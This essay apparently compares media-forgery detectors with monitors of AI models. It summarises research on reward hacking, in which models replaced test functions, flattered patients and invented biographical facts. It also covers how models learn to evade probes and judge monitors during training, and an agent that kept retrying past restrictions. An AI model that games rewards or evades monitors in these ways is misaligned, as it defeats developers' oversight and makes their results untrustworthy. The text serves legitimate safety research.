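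### What shifts the balance to the defender

A defense can succeed even if evasion remains possible, as long as evading it takes more effort than it is worth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experts and attack programs can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading AI systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes.

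Secrecy can make evasion harder, and it works best when the secret is easy to replace. If a detector is safe only because nobody knows its design, a single leak can defeat it for good. By contrast, Chen and colleagues kept their random choice of measurements secret, and a defender who suspected a leak could draw a new set and retrain. Chen and colleagues are less hopeful about an older idea, in which the detector gives random verdicts on items near its threshold to confuse anyone probing it. This only increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, and it makes the detector less accurate for everyone else.

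Limits on queries work well when combined with frequent retraining. In one of Lowd and Meek's tests, the median attack on a spam filter took 119,000 queries. If each account were limited to 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need about four months, and a filter retrained every month would change before the attack was finished. But an attacker with 100 accounts would need little more than a day.

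A retrained detector may also keep many of its old weaknesses, because it usually has the same backbone and much of the same training data as the previous version. The attacker can then start from the last successful fake instead of from scratch. Changing the backbone or the kind of evidence the detector uses should help more than repeating the same training, but it takes longer and may introduce new false positives.

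A defender also can't retrain a detector on the fakes it missed, which are the ones that matter most, until someone recognizes them as fake. Email users report spam that reaches them, so a filter's developer soon hears about a new trick, but a forged photograph may go unreported if everyone believes it. The attacker can then keep using the same method for a long time, even if the defender could have responded to it quickly.

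Penalties need a clear sign of bad intent. A public detector can't penalize people for submitting fakes, because many honest users submit suspicious pictures or essays to find out whether they are fake. A forger can therefore practise on the same service without being penalized. A platform that checks what people publish has a better reason to penalize someone who uploads one fake after another.

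Sometimes an investigator also gets the last move by waiting. After a forger publishes a video, the forger can't alter the copies other people hold, while forensic methods keep improving. A fake that passed every test in 2012 may fail one in 2026. This helps a court or a historian, for whom a late answer is still useful, but not a bank that has already sent money to someone using a cloned voice.

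## What carries over to monitors of AI actions

A developer that monitors its own AI model has advantages over a platform that checks strangers' pictures. The developer owns both the model and the monitor, can see everything the model reads and writes, and decides how many attempts the model gets. But if the monitor's verdicts affect the reward during training, the model gets feedback that few forgers get. The table compares a forger's situation with that of an AI model during such training and in use.

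| Condition | Forger facing a media detector | AI model in training | AI model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the classifier | Anything from the full parameters to nothing | Verdicts or scores, and gradients if the developer trains through a probe | Usually none, but possibly general knowledge of how monitors work |
| Feedback | A score or verdict on each submission | A reward for every attempt | Often none, unless the monitor blocks an action |
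| Free retries | Often thousands | Often more than 100,000 | Few if an alarm stops the work, more if it doesn't |
| What must be preserved | The look, sound or meaning of the fake | Whatever earns the reward | The harmful effect |
| Evidence | Often a faint trace that compression can erase | The whole output and the activations | The same, plus the instructions and earlier actions |
| Shared base model | Sometimes, if the detector uses a public backbone | Often | Often |
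| Who can retrain | Both sides | Training changes the model, and the developer can update the monitor | Usually only the developer |

### Feedback and retries

Training under a monitor is most like training a text generator against a detector, because the algorithm learns from every attempt and can fail without consequence. In the main experiment on this question, one training run had 400 steps of 256 attempts each, or 102,400 attempts, about ten times as many as Nicks and colleagues needed to weaken OpenAI's text detector. The mechanism is the same, and experiments with monitors have given similar results.

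A deployed model doesn't have the monitor's parameters, may never find out that an action raised an alarm, and usually can't practise an action before taking it. Most of the near-perfect attacks on image detectors needed gradients, scores or many queries, so evasion should be much harder for a deployed model. But this is an inference from the difference in conditions, and the forensic experiments can't show how far a capable model could make up for missing feedback by reasoning about its monitor.

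A model may also have more chances to retry than it seems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work unaided for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that can halt a session until the user has reviewed it. Halting at an alarm prevents the model from retrying without review, but false alarms interrupt legitimate work.

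### What a harmful action has to preserve

A forger can change anything about a picture that its viewers won't notice or mind. An AI model disguising a harmful action has to preserve the action's effect, which rules out some disguises. But there is no agreed measure of how much two actions differ, so nobody can say how much this requirement protects a monitor.

In training, the requirement can work in the developer's favor. A fake photograph is still fake even if it matches real ones perfectly, but a program that matches honest work in everything it does is honest work. Training against a detector can therefore only make a forger's generator more deceptive, while training against a monitor can make an AI model either more deceptive or better behaved, depending on how the developer does it.

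### How strong the evidence is

Harmful actions often leave evidence that is much plainer than a pattern of faint pixel differences. If a backup is deleted, its absence can be seen, and a log may record who deleted it. The model's activations may also contain clear evidence, such as the signs of cheating that Goodfire's probes detect, although the company has a commercial interest in such tools.

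OpenAI found that each step its long-running model took could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved, so its new monitor reviews the entire sequence. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and what they missed was of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had developed the safeguards in response to these same kinds of failure.

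Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor evidence that forensic analysts never have. This evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what that reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests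 models before release, similarly reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Shared models and retraining

monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. The risk of shared blind spots, which so far is only an inference from image detectors, therefore applies to many current monitors. A probe is tied even more closely to the agent, because it reads the agent's own activations. Any training that changes the agent also changes what the probe receives.

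Once a model is in use, retraining favors the developer, who can update the monitor at any time while the model's parameters usually stay fixed until the next release. A forger, by contrast, can change methods as soon as a detector improves. But as with forged photographs, someone has to recognize what the monitor missed before retraining can correct it.

### Training a small model under a monitor

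*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides the main direct evidence on what happens when a monitor affects the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on three tasks whose rewards it could exploit.

| Task | What the developer wants | How the model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that pass a set of tests | Replace the function that runs the tests |
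| Medical chat | Advice that agrees with a physician's answer | Agree with a patient's wrong guess, which earns half the reward |
| Biography | A detailed and accurate paragraph about a famous person | Invent facts, because detail counts double |

Nobody prompted the model to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time, because cheating began at different points in different runs.

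They used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe that followed Kramár and colleagues' design and was trained on examples from outside the task, such as deception for the coding task. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of cheating that didn't mention the loophole. For the main coding experiments, they set both monitors to a 5% false positive rate on validation data and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor raised an alarm.

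Models trained under penalties from these monitors learned to get past them. On the coding task, most runs still ended in cheating. The trained models solved slightly more problems than the original model when the monitor was a judge, and slightly fewer when it was a probe. Both groups of trained models did far worse than models trained with the loophole closed.

### Why accuracy before training predicted little

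Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that can't be evaded. They labeled each attempt correctly, then reversed a random share of the labels, so the errors had no pattern that training could exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at both suppressing cheating and preserving performance.

A comparison of expected rewards helps to explain this. A correct program earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for compiling, and a successful cheat earned the same 3.5. The figures in the paper fit a penalty of 3 points. With a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earns on average

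3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

When cheating began to spread, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded. If the monitor also wrongly penalizes 10% of honest attempts, they earn on average

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work therefore pays better, provided that training can't lower the 90%.

The same arithmetic gives a general condition. Let r be the share of cheating that the monitor flags, f its false positive rate, s the share of honest attempts that succeed, and P the penalty. If every program compiles, honest work pays better when

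P(r − f) > 3(1 − s).

With P = 3 and s = 0.35, r − f has to exceed 0.65. The difference is 0.8 for the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and 0.4 for the one with 70%. In a test on programs from the coding task, the real probe flagged 51% of the cheating programs and 9.6% of the honest ones, a difference of 0.41. By this calculation, cheating earned more reward than honest work from the start under both the real probe and the simulated 70% monitor. The two began with almost the same incentive, so any advantage of the simulated monitor probably arose later, because its r stayed at 70% while the real probe's could fall.

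Real judges also differed in ways that a test on fixed examples didn't reveal. Four judge models had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. Models trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained under Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing judges for their robustness and for errors that don't follow a pattern, rather than for accuracy alone. A developer would probably have to try a monitor in a small training run to find out how robust it is.

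Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on outputs from three earlier coding runs in which the model had cheated. The probe was 93.5% accurate on test examples, and it suppressed cheating in repeats of those three runs and in seven new ones. The model showed no sign of adapting to the probe in the repeated runs, but in the new runs it adapted about as much as it had to the original probe. A developer who saw only the low rate of cheating might have trusted the new probe too much. Repeating a training run exactly is also too expensive for most large models.

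### How strongly to penalize

A stronger penalty reduces the gain from cheating but increases the gain from evading the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before cheating emerged. They varied it by changing the size of the penalty, the monitor's threshold, and whether the penalty rose with the monitor's score.

Cheating became less common as this ratio rose, with a correlation of −0.65. With probes, adaptation to the monitor became more common as the ratio rose, though the correlation was only 0.24. Small or rare penalties failed because the model could cheat, accept an occasional penalty and still gain overall. But when the penalty rose with the score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs broke down and produced only incorrect programs.

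The developer can also use screening, which drops flagged attempts from training instead of penalizing them. Screening with a probe stopped the model from adapting to the probe. The model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, because those attempts stayed in the training data and received full reward. Screening with a judge brought no benefit.

Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. On the standard coding problems, which the original model solved about 20% of the time, every unmonitored run ended in cheating. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, and the cheating emerged about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating rather than just delayed it. Wong and colleagues suggest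 that frequent rewards for correct answers keep the model working honestly. In the condition above, a higher s also means that a weaker monitor is enough. At s = 0.5, for example, r − f only has to exceed 0.5.

### Improved monitors on the other two tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to medical chat and biographies. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more cheating and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and used the probe to screen rather than to penalize. The table shows how each monitor changed the rate of cheating compared with unmonitored training.

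| Task and monitor | Before the improvements | After the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it. The biography probe still caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training. Easier problems and screening made its results slightly worse, so the recommendations don't hold in every setting.

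Suppressing the cheating also didn't teach the model everything a sound reward would have. After training without a monitor, only 11% of the factual claims in the model's biographies were supported by reference material. Training with the improved judge raised this to 32%, which was above the 23% before training but below the 49% after training without the loophole.

The thresholds that worked in training would be useless in most services. On test examples, the original medical probe caught 18% of the cheating at a false positive rate of 10%. The improved version caught 75%, but at a false positive rate of 48%. A developer may be able to tolerate screening out half of the honest attempts in training, though this wastes computation and training examples. No company could investigate half of its users' harmless conversations, so the same monitor would need a much higher threshold in use. A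 good result in training is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would work there.

These experiments used one small model, which wrote no reasoning before answering, and loopholes the researchers already understood. A larger model might find subtler ways around a monitor, but a large developer can also afford better monitors. Wong and colleagues found no method that eliminated cheating without reducing performance, and they stress that monitoring can't replace careful task design.

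### Refitting the monitor as the model changes

The probes in that study stayed fixed while the model changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes refitted after every change to the model. The researchers used the probes' gradients to train two models that complied with harmful requests and a third that sometimes gave dishonest answers. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

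Training against fixed probes left harmfulness high. With refitted probes, the models gave far fewer harmful answers and became more honest, while keeping at least 95% of their average score on general tests. They often treated harmful requests as requests for something innocent, such as a recipe, and rarely refused them outright. Afterwards, a new probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless answers, and honest from dishonest ones, about as well as a probe on the original model.

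So training against a probe doesn't always destroy the evidence that probes rely on. Updating the monitor may block evasions quickly enough that better behavior becomes the easier way to reduce the penalty. But nothing in this training rewarded harmful or dishonest answers. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, cheating earned as much as a correct answer, which gave the model a strong incentive to keep cheating. Refitted probes have yet to be tested under that incentive.

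### Keeping a monitor out of training

A developer can also hold a monitor back, so that its verdicts never affect the reward. Training then does not directly reward the model for evading this monitor. If the model has learned to evade the other monitors, the held-out one may still detect its misbehavior. For much the same reason, researchers test ordinary classifiers on examples they kept out of training.

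The held-out monitor has to differ substantially from the others. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that had not affected the reward fell by 30% to 34%. They caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have done better. Still, the result is consistent with the correlated errors seen in panels of language models. A monitor that uses another kind of evidence would probably be a better choice. For example, Rivera Soto and colleagues' style detector withstood text generators trained against a different detector.

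Even occasional use of a held-out monitor makes it somewhat less useful. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a model that cheats, and the monitor flags 90% of those models. If the developer discards every flagged run, and false alarms are rare, the share of cheating models among the remaining runs falls from 20% to about 2.4%. But the monitor missed all the cheating models that remain, so the developer would need a different monitor to detect them later unless their behavior changes.

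A developer who keeps a monitor out of training also gives up a signal that might have improved the model. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that detection methods robust enough to withstand training pressure could help produce well-behaved models as well as diagnose bad ones. If the best monitor stays out of training, a weaker one has to discourage cheating, and Wong and colleagues found that weak pressure often failed to do so.

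The developer can recover some of this loss by repairing the task. When a held-out monitor reveals that a model has been replacing its tests, an engineer can make the tests impossible to replace and train again. Cheating in that way then no longer increases the reward, and the model has had no practice at evading the monitor. This works for a loophole that someone can identify and close, but it is harder for flattery or invented facts, where the flaw is in how the reward scores answers.

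### What developers do now

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed outline of its monitoring system. Besides the layers described earlier, the system includes an automated investigation before people become involved. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced models. A developer can monitor a training run without using the monitor's verdicts in the reward. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits samples of internal traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week outside test found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on July 21.

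Monitors are also only one of several protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists them alongside training for good behavior, sandboxes that restrict what an agent can reach, and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines monitoring with fixed tests and adversarial audits. An agent that evades its monitor may still lack the access it needs to do serious damage, whereas a forger who gets past a photo detector usually only has to convince the people who see the picture.

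### What a model in use might know

Monitors may be no safer than media detectors, mainly because an AI model can reason about its monitor. A language model may have read published research on monitoring in training. If the monitor is built on the same base model, the language model may also be able to predict what it would overlook, much as an image attacker practices on a substitute for the real detector. Language models broke published image defenses in Carlini and colleagues' benchmark, but they could run their attacks and see the results. A deployed model often can't test its monitor this way.

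Current evidence of the danger is strongest for training, where feedback is plentiful and researchers have measured evasion directly. A model in use has no gradients to learn from and can't retry without penalty. This should make evasion harder, but each new model may be better at evading the monitor without these advantages.

Outside evaluators could narrow this uncertainty. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent testers work inside AI companies and check specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. Coverage matters as much as accuracy because a monitor that covers 80% of what agents do and catches 90% of the harmful actions within that share catches only 72% overall, and fewer if an agent can tell which systems lack a monitor.
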